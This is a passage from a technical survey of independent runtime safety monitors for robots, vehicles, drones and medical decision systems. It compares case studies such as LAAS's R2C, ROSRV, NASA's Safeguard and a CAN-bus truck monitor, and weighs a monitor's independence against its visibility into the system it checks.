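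The kernel has its own timing check to detect late messages, but it cannot detect a validity score that is too high. If a camera program misses a pedestrian and still rates its data at 90, the data satisfies the rule and the function keeps its high level of service. The kernel also depends on the monitored components to carry out most of its decisions. It has more direct control where several components supply the same measurement, because it can receive all the versions and forward only the one that suits the current level.

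#### How fast the kernel can react

The kernel works in cycles. In each cycle it has to process all incoming messages, look for late ones, evaluate the safety rules and select the data to forward. All this has to fit into one period:

N × C₁ + C₂ ≤ T

Here N is the largest number of messages that can arrive in one period, C₁ is the longest time needed to process a message, C₂ is the longest time needed for the checks that run once per cycle, and T is the length of the period. A short period is desirable because a late message can go undetected for up to T.

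Casimiro and colleagues measured the second term for up to 100 rules. With 100 rules, the checks took 6 milliseconds on the FPGA board and at most 0.3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer with a conventional processor. The time grew linearly with the number of rules, so the FPGA version could handle at most about 1,000 rules in a system that must react within 60 milliseconds. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 1.8 metres in that time.

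These figures are somewhat optimistic. Each test rule had one input, one output and a single comparison, and real rules will often be more complicated. The times for the FPGA board are also averages over 100 runs, whereas the inequality requires worst-case times, but this probably matters little because the times varied by only a few microseconds between runs. The experiments show that a kernel can be fast enough, but they did not involve a vehicle, so they do not show how many accidents its rules would prevent.

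#### Checking the monitor

The Raspberry Pi was faster than the FPGA, but it lacked the facilities for an "observer", a separate circuit that the team could add to the FPGA. The observer follows the signals on the chip's internal connections without changing the kernel's code or slowing the kernel down. At the start of each cycle, it sets one counter to the maximum number of messages and another to the time allowed. Each message reduces the first counter by one, and each tick of the clock reduces the second. If too many messages arrive or the time runs out, the observer reports that the kernel has violated its design assumptions.

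Because the observer monitors the kernel, designers must decide what should happen when the kernel fails. Casimiro and colleagues suggest that some vehicles could activate an existing safe-stop function, but they acknowledge that other systems may not have one. The observer is on the same chip as the kernel, so it cannot report a fault that disables the whole chip.

### Experimental cars

A research car is hard to certify because its software keeps changing. An independent monitor can help because its rules can stay the same while researchers replace the planner or the perception software. The Heudiasyc laboratory in Compiègne, France, took this approach with an independent component it named the Safety-Bag, after the older term.

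*Ensuring the safety of autonomous demonstrator vehicles* (2015) concludes that experiments with the laboratory's vehicles carry serious risks and that a Safety-Bag can considerably reduce their severity. *Risk reduction of experimental autonomous vehicles* describes the method for reaching such conclusions, which uses a severity scale and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and rate the consequences.

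A planner might suddenly command a sharp turn at high speed. If the car had no monitor, engineers would give this failure one of the highest severity ratings, because the car could leave the road. A monitor that blocks sharp turns above a certain speed doesn't make the planner less likely to fail, but it makes the effect of the failure milder, which lowers the rating. This is why the laboratory's results concern the severity of risks.

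In *Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles*, Brini, Crubille and colleagues (2018) add a second analysis, HazOp-UML. Analysts diagram how people and the system interact, then go through the diagrams with guide words such as "no", "more" or "too late". For a step in which the driver takes back control, "too late" would lead them to ask what happens if the driver reacts after the car has left its lane. Unlike FMEA, which begins with a component failure, this method can also find hazards that arise when every component works as its designers intended.

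The two analyses produce the requirements that the Safety-Bag checks while the car is running, which Brini and colleagues call "safety necessities". The Safety-Bag compares the car's state with its safety rules and can either take an action or disable one. Disabling an action is often less disruptive. A car that is prevented from accelerating can still steer and brake, so it can finish a manoeuvre that an emergency stop would interrupt.

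Brini and colleagues tested two of these requirements by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults to see whether the monitor would respond correctly. They used a robotised Renault Fluence and a vehicle-in-the-loop testbed, which combines a vehicle with simulated surroundings. Simulation is useful here because a missed hazard causes no damage.

The tests support only the conclusion that the Safety-Bag can enforce two particular requirements under the faults the researchers chose. The broader conclusion that it reduces risk depends on analyses in which the monitor's own designers judged how much it would help. Such judgements are reasonable for deciding what to build, but they don't measure accidents avoided. A complete analysis also has to include failures of the monitor, such as braking on a clear road when another car is close behind.

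### Ending a drone's flight

A drone in flight has no simple safe state for a monitor to switch it to, because it falls if its motors stop. NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a small unit for geofencing, which means keeping a drone inside a permitted area and out of prohibited ones. Many autopilots can do this themselves, but if an autopilot crashes or miscalculates the drone's position, its geofence fails too, just when the drone is most likely to fly somewhere it shouldn't. Safeguard is therefore separate from the autopilot and determines the drone's position independently.

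As the drone approaches a boundary, Safeguard gives a warning so the autopilot or the pilot can turn back. If the drone continues, Safeguard can end the flight by cutting power to the motors. It has to do this well before the boundary, because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Safeguard therefore continually predicts where the drone could come down.

Without air resistance, a drone in level flight at speed v and height h travels a horizontal distance of v × √(2h/g) after its motors stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second and a height of 80 metres, the drone falls for about 4 seconds and lands about 61 metres further on. At a height of 20 metres, it travels half as far. Air resistance usually shortens this distance, but a strong tailwind can lengthen it. A fixed safety margin would therefore be either too small for a high, fast drone or needlessly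 large for a low, slow one.

Safeguard's own positioning protects against faults in the autopilot's receiver and navigation software. But if both units use satellite signals, a jammer can disturb both, and only a position source that doesn't depend on satellites would help. The autopilot can correct the problem after a warning only if it is still working.

NASA has flown prototypes of the unit on small drones. These flights test the unit's predictions under real wind and with real positioning errors, which a proof of the geofencing algorithm cannot do. They are less suited to measuring how often the unit fails, because rare failures may not appear in any reasonable number of flights. These failures include unnecessary interventions as well as missed hazards. A flight-termination unit that acts wrongly destroys a healthy drone and may injure someone below, whereas a train only has to wait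 when ELEKTRA's safety bag wrongly rejects a route.

### Collision avoidance in driverless vehicles

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a Safety Monitor for unmanned ground vehicles that is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems and can slow or stop the vehicle when the vehicle breaks a safety rule. The monitor is meant to keep the vehicle a safe distance from people without barriers around it. Because the monitor is separate, engineers can test the vehicle's safety behaviour independently of its other functions.

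The rules can change with the mission and with how close people are. This makes the monitor more permissive, since a vehicle can drive faster on an empty site than in a crowd. But if the monitor gets information about the mission or nearby people from the vehicle's main software, an error in that software could cause the monitor to apply the wrong rules.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, described a comparable safeguard for public roads in its 2017 safety report. Independent collision-avoidance systems scan the road immediately ahead of and behind the car, and can slow or stop it if the main system misses an object or fails to respond to one. The report also describes a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the primary one fails, and independent power supplies for critical driving systems.

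The secondary computer protects against the primary computer crashing, while the collision-avoidance systems protect against the main system overlooking a cyclist while it is still running. The collision-avoidance systems give less protection if they share sensors, processing or training data with the main system, and the general description does not specify whether they do.

A collision-avoidance channel can still be much simpler than the main driving system, because it needs to cover only a short stretch of road. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, or about 15 metres if the channel takes 0.2 seconds to react. On a wet road that allows only half the deceleration, the total is about 27 metres. Within that distance the channel has to detect solid obstacles, but it doesn't have to identify them or plan a route around them.

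## Checkers, safety managers and guardian agents inside the control architecture

A planetary rover is allowed to drive and to drill, but driving off with its drill still in the ground is dangerous. A monitor that detects only solid obstacles can't prevent this. It needs to know which activities are under way, and the easiest place to find that out is inside the robot's own control software.

### What a monitor can see and stop at each layer

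Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, describe three software layers that most complex autonomous systems use. The decisional layer makes the plan. The executive layer breaks the plan into elementary functions, starts them in order and reacts when one fails. The functional layer connects these functions to the sensors and actuators, and has to meet real-time deadlines.

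In the warehouse robot, the decisional layer might choose to fetch one shelf before another. The executive layer turns this into driving to the shelf, lifting it and driving to the packing station. The functional layer turns "drive" into wheel speeds, many times a second.

| Position of the monitor | What it can see | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the decisional layer | Goals and the planned order of actions | A plan, or a step that has not begun | Errors in carrying out a sound plan |
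| Between the executive and functional layers | Requests and the list of running activities | A request or a whole activity | An activity that goes wrong while it runs |
| In the functional layer, near the hardware | Speeds, forces, distances and motor commands | A single movement | A dangerous combination of movements that each look normal |

The monitor's position also affects how long each check can take. Checking a plan can take a second if the robot is standing still, but a check on a motor command must finish before the next command is due.

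A monitor at any of these positions usually runs on the robot's own computers, which are not very dependable. *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012) summarizes Carlson's analysis of 24 ground robots, many used in military and rescue missions. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures. Their control systems often failed, leaving them unresponsive or moving uncontrollably until they were rebooted. A monitor that is only a program in the control system may well fail at the same time.

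### Checking requests before they start

The Request and Report Checker (R2C) sits between the executive and functional layers. Py and Ingrand (2004), in *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, developed this kind of real-time execution control at LAAS-CNRS. Lussier and colleagues call it the Request and Resource Checker and place it in the laboratory's standard robot architecture, which combines the decisional and executive layers. In that architecture, a planner produces high-level plans, a program called OpenPRS turns them into requests, and R2C receives each request before the functional module that would carry it out.

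R2C's central part is a state checker, which holds a model of the running activities and the constraints they must obey. It receives requests to start activities, and reports from the modules when activities end or fail. If a request would break a constraint, R2C can reject the request or stop the conflicting activity.

Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013), in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, give a constraint that suits a Mars rover: it must not move while it is communicating. Their test robot, Dala, has a navigation module with a "GoTo" service and an antenna module that simulates contact with an orbiter. Let m stand for "a movement is running" and c for "communication is running". The constraint is then:

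not (m and c)

Suppose OpenPRS first sends the antenna module a request to communicate. No movement is running, so R2C forwards the request and sets c to true. Because of a mistake in the plan, OpenPRS then requests a GoTo before the antenna has finished. R2C computes that this would make m and c both true, and rejects the request before it reaches the navigation module. OpenPRS receives the refusal and can wait or request a new plan. Once the antenna module reports that it has finished, R2C sets c to false and accepts the same GoTo request.

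R2C has to count an activity as running from the moment it forwards the request to start it. If R2C set c to true only when the antenna module confirmed that it had started, a GoTo request arriving just before the confirmation would also pass.

Engineers might prefer the opposite priority, because an orbiter is overhead only briefly. R2C would then stop the movement to let the antenna start. This is slower than refusing a request, because an interrupted activity in the LAAS architecture runs its own code to end safely before it reports back, and a rover needs a moment to come to rest. R2C would have to hold back the antenna request until the report arrived. It would also depend on the navigation module to carry out the order to stop, and a crashed module can't be relied on to do that.

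Reports can also trigger an intervention. If the rover may drive only while its positioning module is running, a report that positioning has failed makes the current movement unacceptable, even without a new request.

#### How R2C checks many constraints quickly

Engineers write the constraints in a language called ExoGEN, and R2C stores them as an ordered binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, each asked at most once. For the rover, the first question is whether communication is running. If not, the state is acceptable. If so, the second question is whether a movement is running, and if it is, the state is unacceptable.

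Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 possible states, but the checker reaches an answer after at most 20 tests. The longest possible check is therefore easy to calculate, which is valuable in a real-time system. For some sets of constraints, however, the diagram becomes very large and uses a lot of memory.

#### What R2C shares with the robot

R2C has its own rules, so it won't necessarily repeat a mistake made by the planner. But almost all its information comes from the software it checks. If the antenna module reports too early that it has finished, R2C will let the rover drive during the transmission. If the rover slides down a slope, m stays false because no module has started a movement.

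R2C also checks each activity as a whole, so it would accept the request "Go to the rock" even when a fault in the obstacle-avoidance code is about to steer the rover into a boulder on the way. It therefore protects well against a planner that combines actions wrongly, but only weakly against bad sensing or motor control. Lussier and colleagues name Rackham, a robot tour guide at a space museum in Toulouse, as one robot that has used the wider architecture. A robot that moves among visitors would need a collision monitor as well as R2C.

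### Building the rules into the modules

The LAAS researchers later moved such constraints down into the functional layer. Bensalem and colleagues translate the robot's modules into BIP, a framework that models software as small state machines joined by connectors, which specify which steps of different machines may happen together. For the rover, a connector could allow a movement to start only together with a step that the antenna can take only when idle. While the antenna is busy, that step is unavailable, so the movement cannot begin.

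A program called the BIP engine then runs the resulting functional layer, so no request can bypass the rules. This guarantees that the functional layer will not enter the states the engineers have ruled out, even if the planner has bugs. The guarantee doesn't cover the C and C++ code inside each module, which could still miscalculate the distance to a boulder, for example. Bensalem and colleagues leave that code to other verification methods.

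Too many constraints can also cause a deadlock, in which parts of the robot wait for each other forever. This happens, for example, if the camera may take a picture only after the rover has moved, and the rover may move only after the camera has taken a picture. Bensalem and colleagues used a separate tool to search for deadlocks before running the robot, and proved that a substantial part of Dala's functional layer had none. The BIP version ran more slowly than the original but remained practical on the real robot.

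In this design, the monitor is barely a separate component. The engine that enforces the rules also runs the modules, so if it crashes, both enforcement and the modules stop. The rules are still specified separately, which protects against planning mistakes, but the monitor has little other independence.

### Intercepting messages between programs

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages. One program publishes laser scans, for instance, and another subscribes to them. In the original version of ROS, a central program called the master helps publishers and subscribers find each other, and they then communicate directly.

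ROSRV, which Huang, Erdogan and colleagues presented in 2014, uses this arrangement. It places its own program in front of the master. When a planner looks up where to send its speed commands, ROSRV gives it the address of a monitor, which passes the commands on to the motor program. Neither the planner's code nor the motor program's has to change. Engineers write a safety property, and a tool uses it to generate a monitor that can forward, alter or drop each message.

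The researchers' test vehicle, a LandShark ground robot, carried a paintball gun on a turret. One of their monitors prevented the robot from shooting itself by tracking the turret's position messages and dropping any command to fire while the gun pointed at the robot. The command to fire is the same wherever the gun points, so the monitor has to store information from an earlier position message to decide whether to let the command through.

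ROSRV can also restrict which programs may publish or subscribe to a given kind of message. The original ROS had almost no access control, so any program on the network could send a command to the wheels.

The monitors have their own specification and run as separate programs, so a crash of the planner does not necessarily stop them. However, they share the network, the message content and often the computer with the system they monitor. If the turret's sensor reports the wrong angle, the monitor lets the robot fire at itself. A program that writes directly to the motor hardware bypasses the monitor because it sends no ROS message to intercept. The central program in front of the master is another weak point, since every new connection depends on it.

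### One module in charge of safety

In the 1990s, staff and students at Lancaster University built LUCIE, an autonomous excavator. They chose an excavator because it was already a capable arm with four degrees of freedom but had no automation (Seward, Margrave and colleagues, 1996, *LUCIE the Robot Excavator*). LUCIE was meant to dig trenches without human help, adapting to different soils and coping with obstructions.

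*Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (Seward, Pace and colleagues, 2000) introduces the excavator's "safety manager", an autonomous module responsible for every aspect of safety during operation. Its duty is much wider than R2C's. A list of forbidden requests does not cover a person who walks within reach of the arm, or a trench edge that starts to give way under the tracks. The team therefore carried out a hazard analysis early in the design and used the results to specify what the safety manager had to do. The reverse order would be hard, because a module built first can only protect against the hazards that its sensors and interventions happen to suit.

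"Autonomous" here means that the safety manager decides what is safe, while separate software controls the digging. The same analysis calls the safety manager central to the control system's architecture, which makes it hard to keep independent, because it exchanges information with many other modules. If those modules need an approval signal from it before each movement, the machine stops when the safety manager fails, but if they keep moving until they receive a stop signal, the machine carries on digging with no protection.

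*The Ranger Robotic Satellite Servicer and Its Autonomous Software-Based Safety System*, a 2004 article by Roderick and colleagues, uses "autonomous" to describe the safety system rather than the robot. Ranger was a University of Maryland robot with dexterous arms for repairing satellites, intended for a trial in the Space Shuttle's cargo bay. Human operators controlled the arms, but the safety system acted without waiting for them because an operator on the ground would have been too slow. If signals took five seconds for the round trip, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel half a metre before a command to stop could reach it.

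NASA required that no combination of two failures in a Shuttle payload could cause a catastrophe. For a robot arm like Ranger's, which might strike the Shuttle, this meant at least three independent protections. Software can easily supply several, such as separate checks on position, speed and force. But if the position and speed checks use the same joint sensor, one broken sensor disables both. Ranger never flew on the Shuttle, so its safety system has no record in orbit.

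### Explicit safety rules for medical decisions

A monitor can also check advice. John Fox and Subrata Das's book *Safe and Sound* (2000) deals with AI systems that recommend medical treatment by weighing the arguments for and against each option. Fox and Das add a "guardian agent" that checks proposed actions against explicit safety rules. Companies now use the same term for products that supervise AI software agents.

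Suppose a cancer patient is taking a drug that can damage the kidneys. The decision system recommends a second drug because it works well against the tumour, but that drug can also damage the kidneys. A safety rule might forbid any treatment that worsens a hazard the current treatment has created. Because the rule isn't specific to kidneys or to these drugs, the guardian can combine it with medical facts about side effects and apply it to many pairs of treatments.

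Fox and Das express such rules in a formal logic that can state what is permitted and what is obligatory. Obligations are important in medicine because blocking an action does not leave the patient in a safe state, as when an untreated tumour keeps growing. A guardian that could only block actions would make some patients worse off, so it also needs rules that require actions, such as regular blood tests during treatment that strains the kidneys.

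These rules, like those in ELEKTRA's safety bag, are short enough for a specialist to read and dispute. A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can see which rule caused it.

The guardian is independent in its rules and purpose, but it reads the same patient record as the decision system and very likely the same drug database. If the record omits kidney disease, both systems will accept the second drug. A second medical database might reveal a missing side effect, but only a new test or a question to the patient can reveal a missing diagnosis. The doctor who receives the advice may notice the omission, but a robot that moves by itself has no equivalent human check.

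### Detecting contact through the robot's own joints

A robot that hands parts to a person cannot treat every touch as an accident. Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center addressed this in *Towards the Robotic Co-Worker*, published in 2011, which includes an emergency layer for a robot arm that works beside people. The arm has a torque sensor in each joint. Its software calculates the torque that the planned movement should require and compares it with the measured value:

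external torque = measured torque − expected torque

If the model predicts 20 newton-metres at a joint and the sensor measures 26, something outside the robot is causing the other 6. Half a metre from the joint, this is a force of about 12 newtons, a light push. The arm can then stop, or become compliant so that a trapped person can push it away.

The right reaction depends on the task. A push of 12 newtons is normal when someone is guiding the arm by hand, but a warning sign when nobody should be near it. The emergency layer therefore needs the robot's current mode as input from the control software.

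It also shares the joint sensors and the model of the arm with the controller. If the gripper picks up a two-kilogram part that the model leaves out, the layer may stop the arm when nothing has hit it. Held half a metre from a joint, the part adds almost 10 newton-metres, more than the push in the example. If the model instead includes a heavy part that the gripper has dropped, the calculated external torque will be wrong in the other direction, and a real push may partly cancel the error. A pressure-sensitive skin would not depend on the model, but the joint sensors need no extra hardware and respond to contact anywhere on the arm, including places without skin.

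### A safety layer with the controller's view of the world

*Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes a design from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that uses shared sensors. Its "Safety Protection System" for personal robots sits between the controller and the actuators and applies independent rules, called "safety policies". It can slow an actuator or block it completely, and the controller cannot override it.

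Hazard analysis led to 22 policies for a robot that sorts parts and sometimes takes them from a person. Three abort the task, for example when the robot detects fire. Fourteen stop some or all of the actuators, and five slow them down. The system treats forward and backward movement as separate actuators, so a robot in front of a table can still back away from it. If two policies impose different degrees of the same restriction, the more severe one applies, and if they contradict each other, the robot stops.

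#### What the two layers share

The safety layer and the controller use the same sensor functions, which turn raw data into facts such as the distance to the nearest object. When one program requests a new value, a lock makes the others wait until the value is ready, and then all of them can read it.

Some policies also depend on what the controller records about itself. One slows the robot when a person is present and the robot's state information shows that it is carrying an object. Another limits the speed of the arm's tip to 250 millimetres per second, but only while the recorded mode is "reduced speed". A controller that records the wrong mode can therefore turn that limit off without breaking any rule.

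Woodman and colleagues warn of such common-cause failures. If a shared sensor reports too low a speed, the controller accelerates and the safety layer does not detect the problem. They ask designers to look for these cases during hazard analysis and add a second or different sensor. A diagram of the connections from sensors to actuators helps designers find them. In their example, five of six policies depend on a single sensor, so its failure would halt the whole robot.

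#### Confidence in a sensor

Each sensor function also supplies a confidence level. It takes several samples and calculates:

c = 2r − σ/n

Here r is the confidence the policy requires, σ is the standard deviation of the samples, and n is their number. Suppose that r is 0.7 and four readings of a distance are all 900 millimetres. The standard deviation is zero, and the confidence is 1.4, the highest possible value. If the last reading is 920 millimetres instead, the standard deviation rises to 10 and the confidence falls to −1.1, below the required 0.7.

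The formula measures how well the readings agree, not whether they are right, so a sensor that keeps repeating an old value gets the highest confidence. The frozen laser scans that led to a collision at the Swiss exhibition would have received that score too.

Low confidence should restrict the robot, but the effect depends on how engineers write the policy. One form allows movement only if conditions are safe and confidence is high enough, so a broken sensor stops the robot. The other restricts movement if there is danger and confidence is high enough, so a broken sensor can leave the robot unrestricted. Woodman and colleagues use both forms and reduce the problem in the second by requiring less confidence, for instance 0.25 for slowing down near a person. In one of their tests, the printed policy stops the robot if an obstacle is closer than 200 millimetres *and* confidence is at least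 0.7, but they describe the robot stopping if *either* the distance or the confidence is too low. Only the described version protects against a failed sensor, so a programmer who copied the printed one would get the opposite of what the test demonstrated.

#### The trials

The trials used a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot about the height of a counter. In the first trial, the researchers made the controller request forward movement 72 seconds into the task, when the robot was standing at a table. The safety layer blocked the request. Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that this was expected, because the policy always blocks forward movement once the robot has detected a table. The trial shows that the controller cannot bypass an active policy. Testing the part that the two layers share would have required a fault in the table detection.

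Separately, they injected faults into a simulated distance sensor. Two false readings 50 milliseconds apart lowered the confidence, and a complete loss of the signal produced a special error value. Both triggered the policy. Neither fault produced steady, plausible but wrong readings.

The slowest policy was the one that detects people. Recognising a person took about 44 milliseconds, and the policy needed four samples. Over 20 trials, with everything else running on the same processor, the restriction took effect an average of 218 milliseconds after a person appeared. The robot moved at no more than 0.15 metres per second, so it covered at most about 3.3 centimetres in that time. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, it would cover about 33 centimetres before it began to brake.

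Every policy runs as its own thread, a strand of the program that competes with the others for processor time. Woodman and colleagues therefore advise against using a policy for tasks with strict deadlines, such as acting as a watchdog.

The controller in turn depends on the safety layer. When a policy blocks a movement, the controller looks up which policy did so and chooses its next action accordingly, such as driving around an obstruction or negotiating with a person. The robot can therefore often continue its task after an intervention, whereas a simple cut-off would stop it. But the controller doesn't work with the safety layer switched off, so Woodman and colleagues could not run the same robot with and without the layer to measure how many accidents it prevents.

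## The trade-off between separation and visibility

The Bristol safety layer can slow a robot when the robot is carrying an object near a person. The microcontroller on the RoboX tour guides could not have done this, because it received no information about people or objects. But it would have survived a crash of the navigation processor, whereas the Bristol layer shares both a processor and its sensor functions with the controller it checks. Masson finds the same pattern across many designs. Monitors built into the control channel have more powerful ways to detect errors and recover from them, while independent monitors have fewer but can still act when every other mechanism has failed.

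The argument behind this pattern runs as follows:

1. A monitor can act only on what it can observe or infer.
2. The richest information lies inside the monitored system.
3. If the monitor uses that information, one error can mislead both.
4. If the monitor gathers equally rich information with its own sensors, it becomes as complex as the system it watches.
5. Designers therefore usually pay for separation with visibility.

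Each premise is true of many systems but has exceptions, and the exceptions show where a monitor can be both separate and effective.

### Situations that look the same to a monitor

A monitor's response depends only on what it observes, so it responds in the same way to any two situations that produce the same observations. If one is dangerous and the other is harmless, the monitor will either miss the hazard in the first or intervene unnecessarily in the second. For example, a monitor that measures only a rover's speed gets the same reading at a given speed whether or not the drill is in the ground. Even with a faster processor or a better rule, it can only let the rover drive in both cases or stop it in both.

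A monitor with poor visibility can still catch hazards if designers make it assume the worst, as Gorski and Nowicki did with their gas burner, but it will then also intervene in harmless situations that it cannot distinguish from hazards. This matters little if those situations are rare or a stop causes little disruption. It is a serious drawback for a rover that has to drive to do its job. Bansal and colleagues' simulated car braked for obstacles in the next lane because its safety layer had no lane information.

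A monitor can also detect more faults from the same observations by storing them. For example, it can detect a frozen laser scanner from a series of identical scans, but not from a single scan. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes checking an AI model over the present moment, the recent past and the near future. If a model's output must stay between two limits, a check of the present value detects an output that has crossed one. A check of the recent past can detect strange oscillation within the limits, and a trend analysis can warn that the output will cross a limit within the next few cycles.

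Kaakai and Raffi expect this to matter most for persistent errors. A well-designed system usually tolerates one wrong prediction, but if the model stays wrong for several seconds, a second fault elsewhere is more likely to occur in the meantime. They tested only the checks of the present moment, so they support the other two only with a design argument. The monitor loses little independence in any case, because it needs only some memory.

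### From signs of life to internal state

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a person half hidden behind a pallet, and its object detector has missed the person. A monitor's options depend on what it observes.

A monitor that receives only heartbeat signals detects no fault, because the software is running and sends them on time. If the monitor also reads the commands, it finds an order to drive forward at a permitted speed. If it reads all the traffic on the robot's internal network, it can compare the commanded speed with the measured speed and check the robot's mode, but the list of detected objects on the network doesn't include the person.

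A monitor with its own laser scanner detects something solid three metres ahead and can stop the robot. A monitor with access to the internal state of the robot's detector might find that the detector gave "person" a score of 0.45 when it needed 0.5 to report one. The detector was close to reporting a person, but the score does not prove that anyone is there.

The amount of information generally grows in this order, but its usefulness for a particular hazard doesn't. In the example, one distance measurement from a separate scanner is more useful than thousands of internal values. The premise that the richest information lies inside the monitored system is therefore true mainly of its plans, its current activities and the reasons for its actions. An outside observer can hardly tell that a robot is about to turn left. However, the system's information about its surroundings is limited to what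 its own sensors and software have picked up. A monitor with full access to the Knightscope robot's list of detected people would not have found the fallen toddler on it.

#### Sensors in the surroundings

The monitor's sensors don't have to be on the machine. A scanner mounted above a warehouse aisle can detect a person behind a rack before any sensor on the robot could. This helps when somebody steps out directly in front of the robot, which defeats a distance rule. The sensor can also be simple, because it only has to detect whether anything other than the robot is in the aisle. Railways have long used a similar approach, with detectors along the track that show which sections are occupied.

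Such sensors escape many of the faults that affect a robot, such as a dirty lens or a vibrating mount. But they work only where someone has installed them, so they suit a warehouse much better than city streets. They also need a communication link to the robot's monitor, and the monitor must treat a lost link as an occupied aisle, because otherwise a radio failure would look the same as an empty aisle.

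### Using inside information with less risk

A monitor that reads data from the system it monitors can fail along with that system if the data is wrong or if the connection carries a disturbance from one to the other.

A one-way tap solves part of the second problem. It lets the monitor receive data but not send any, so a faulty monitor cannot slow or disrupt the monitored system. A malformed message can still crash a badly written monitor, and a flood of messages can overload it, so the monitor has to check the format of its input and limit how much it processes. Even with these measures, the monitor can receive a wrong speed in a correctly formatted message.

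Plausibility checks can detect some wrong values. A car on a dry road can change its speed by at most about 1 metre per second in a tenth of a second, so if two readings taken that far apart differ by 5 metres per second, at least one is wrong. But an error that grows by only 0.1 metres per second with each reading passes this check every time, and after five seconds the reported speed is wrong by 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour.

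A more detailed model of the vehicle's movement allows a tighter check. Abdo, Malek and colleagues (2024) discuss defences of this kind against attackers who feed false signals to a vehicle's sensors, and point out that the model's accuracy can limit these defences. The tolerance has to be larger than the model's normal error to avoid false alarms, and an attacker can hide a deviation within that tolerance.

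The risk of using the robot's data also depends on whether that data can relax the monitor's limits. Suppose a monitor stops the robot if its own scanner detects an obstacle within two metres, or if the planner's object list contains a person within four metres. If the list omits a person, the robot loses the early warning, but the scanner rule still works. The planner's data can make this monitor stricter but never more lenient. By contrast, a wrong mode in the controller's records can switch off the speed limit on the Bristol robot's arm.

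A single error is most likely to mislead both the planner and the monitor when the monitor can use information from inside the system to relax a rule. Unfortunately, designers often want the information for this purpose. Bansal and colleagues' car needed lane information to drive past a harmless obstacle, and data that could only add restrictions would not have helped it.

### A passive monitor on a truck's network

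Kane and colleagues built a monitor that relied entirely on a network tap (*Runtime Verification*, ed. Bartocci and Majumdar, 2015). It monitored an autonomous heavy truck intended for platoons, in which several trucks follow one another closely. Manufacturers assemble such vehicles from different suppliers' components and cannot inspect the code in some of them. The poor visibility had a commercial cause, and making the monitor less independent would not have fixed it.

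The truck's components communicate over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a network common in road vehicles. Every message goes to every component, so an additional device can listen without sending anything. Kane and colleagues' monitor ran on its own small board. One program translated messages into true-or-false statements, such as "the speed is below 40 miles per hour", and a second program checked these statements against timing rules. One such rule requires cruise control to switch off within 500 milliseconds after the driver presses the brake, and to stay off for 250 milliseconds.

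#### Detecting a violation early

Many monitoring algorithms evaluate a rule only after the whole period it covers has passed. Kane and colleagues designed theirs to report a violation as soon as no later event could change the result. Suppose a rule requires a truck's cruise control to be off from 250 milliseconds to one second after braking. If it is still on at 250 milliseconds, the truck has already broken the rule, and the algorithm can report this three-quarters of a second before the period ends. At 90 kilometres per hour, the truck travels almost 19 metres in that time.

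Early checks take extra computing time, so another version completes the ordinary checks first and uses whatever time is left for early ones. On artificial data, this version detected every violation early when it ran once per millisecond. When it had to run once per microsecond, it had no time left for early checks and reported violations only at the one-second limit, which is still within the guarantee.

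Reading the network at intervals also limits what the monitor can observe. If it samples every 2 milliseconds and three messages about the same value arrive after 0, 1 and 1.5 milliseconds, the sample includes only the last one, and the monitor would miss a dangerous value in either of the first two. Kane and colleagues recommend sampling at least twice as often as the most frequent message arrives.

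#### What the monitor found

The researchers recorded network traffic during robustness tests of the truck, then replayed the recordings to the monitor over a test network. The monitor never ran on the moving truck. It checked six rules every 25 milliseconds. Two checked the "heartbeat", a regular message that shows a component is still working and includes a counter that must increase by one each time. The other four checked for forbidden changes of operating mode.

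The monitor found one clear violation, a heartbeat that arrived too late. It also found heartbeats that arrived on time with a correct counter but had a status bit set to zero. The documentation didn't specify whether this was allowed, so Kane and colleagues could not decide whether it was a fault or a false alarm. Access to a message is of limited use if the monitor's designers don't know exactly what the message means, which is a common problem with other companies' components.

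The remaining alarms, for wrong counter values and forbidden mode changes, were false. The test equipment had injected false messages into the network to see how the truck would react, and the monitor attributed them to the truck. This cause was specific to the test, but any passive monitor checks the values on the network, which may differ from the vehicle's true state, so it would also accept a plausible speed from a broken sensor.

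The case study shows that a cheap, separate board can check timing rules on a real vehicle's data without access to any component's code. It provides little evidence about whether such a board could prevent collisions. Although the monitor could read all the traffic on the network, its six rules used only signals showing whether components were running and which mode they were in. Kane's dissertation, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), adds a template for arguing that engineers can connect such a monitor to a vehicle safely. That is much easier to argue for a device that only receives data.

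A monitor that only listens needs another component to intervene. *RV-ECU* (Daian, Manja and colleagues, 2016) presents a platform that both checks and enforces safety rules on a vehicle's network. Enforcement lets the monitor prevent harm directly, but a fault in the monitor can then disrupt the communication that the vehicle needs to drive.

### Hazards that need little information

Monitors for several important hazards don't need rich sensing, so they can have their own hardware, software and sensors and still be simple. A monitor can detect excessive speed with a wheel sensor and a clock. NASA's Safeguard uses a drone's position, height and velocity to keep it inside a permitted area. It doesn't need camera images or information about the flight's purpose.

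For each of these hazards, engineers can state the limit in terms of a quantity that a sensor measures directly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The monitor doesn't have to recognise people, because a factory can usually accept a robot that stops for boxes too.

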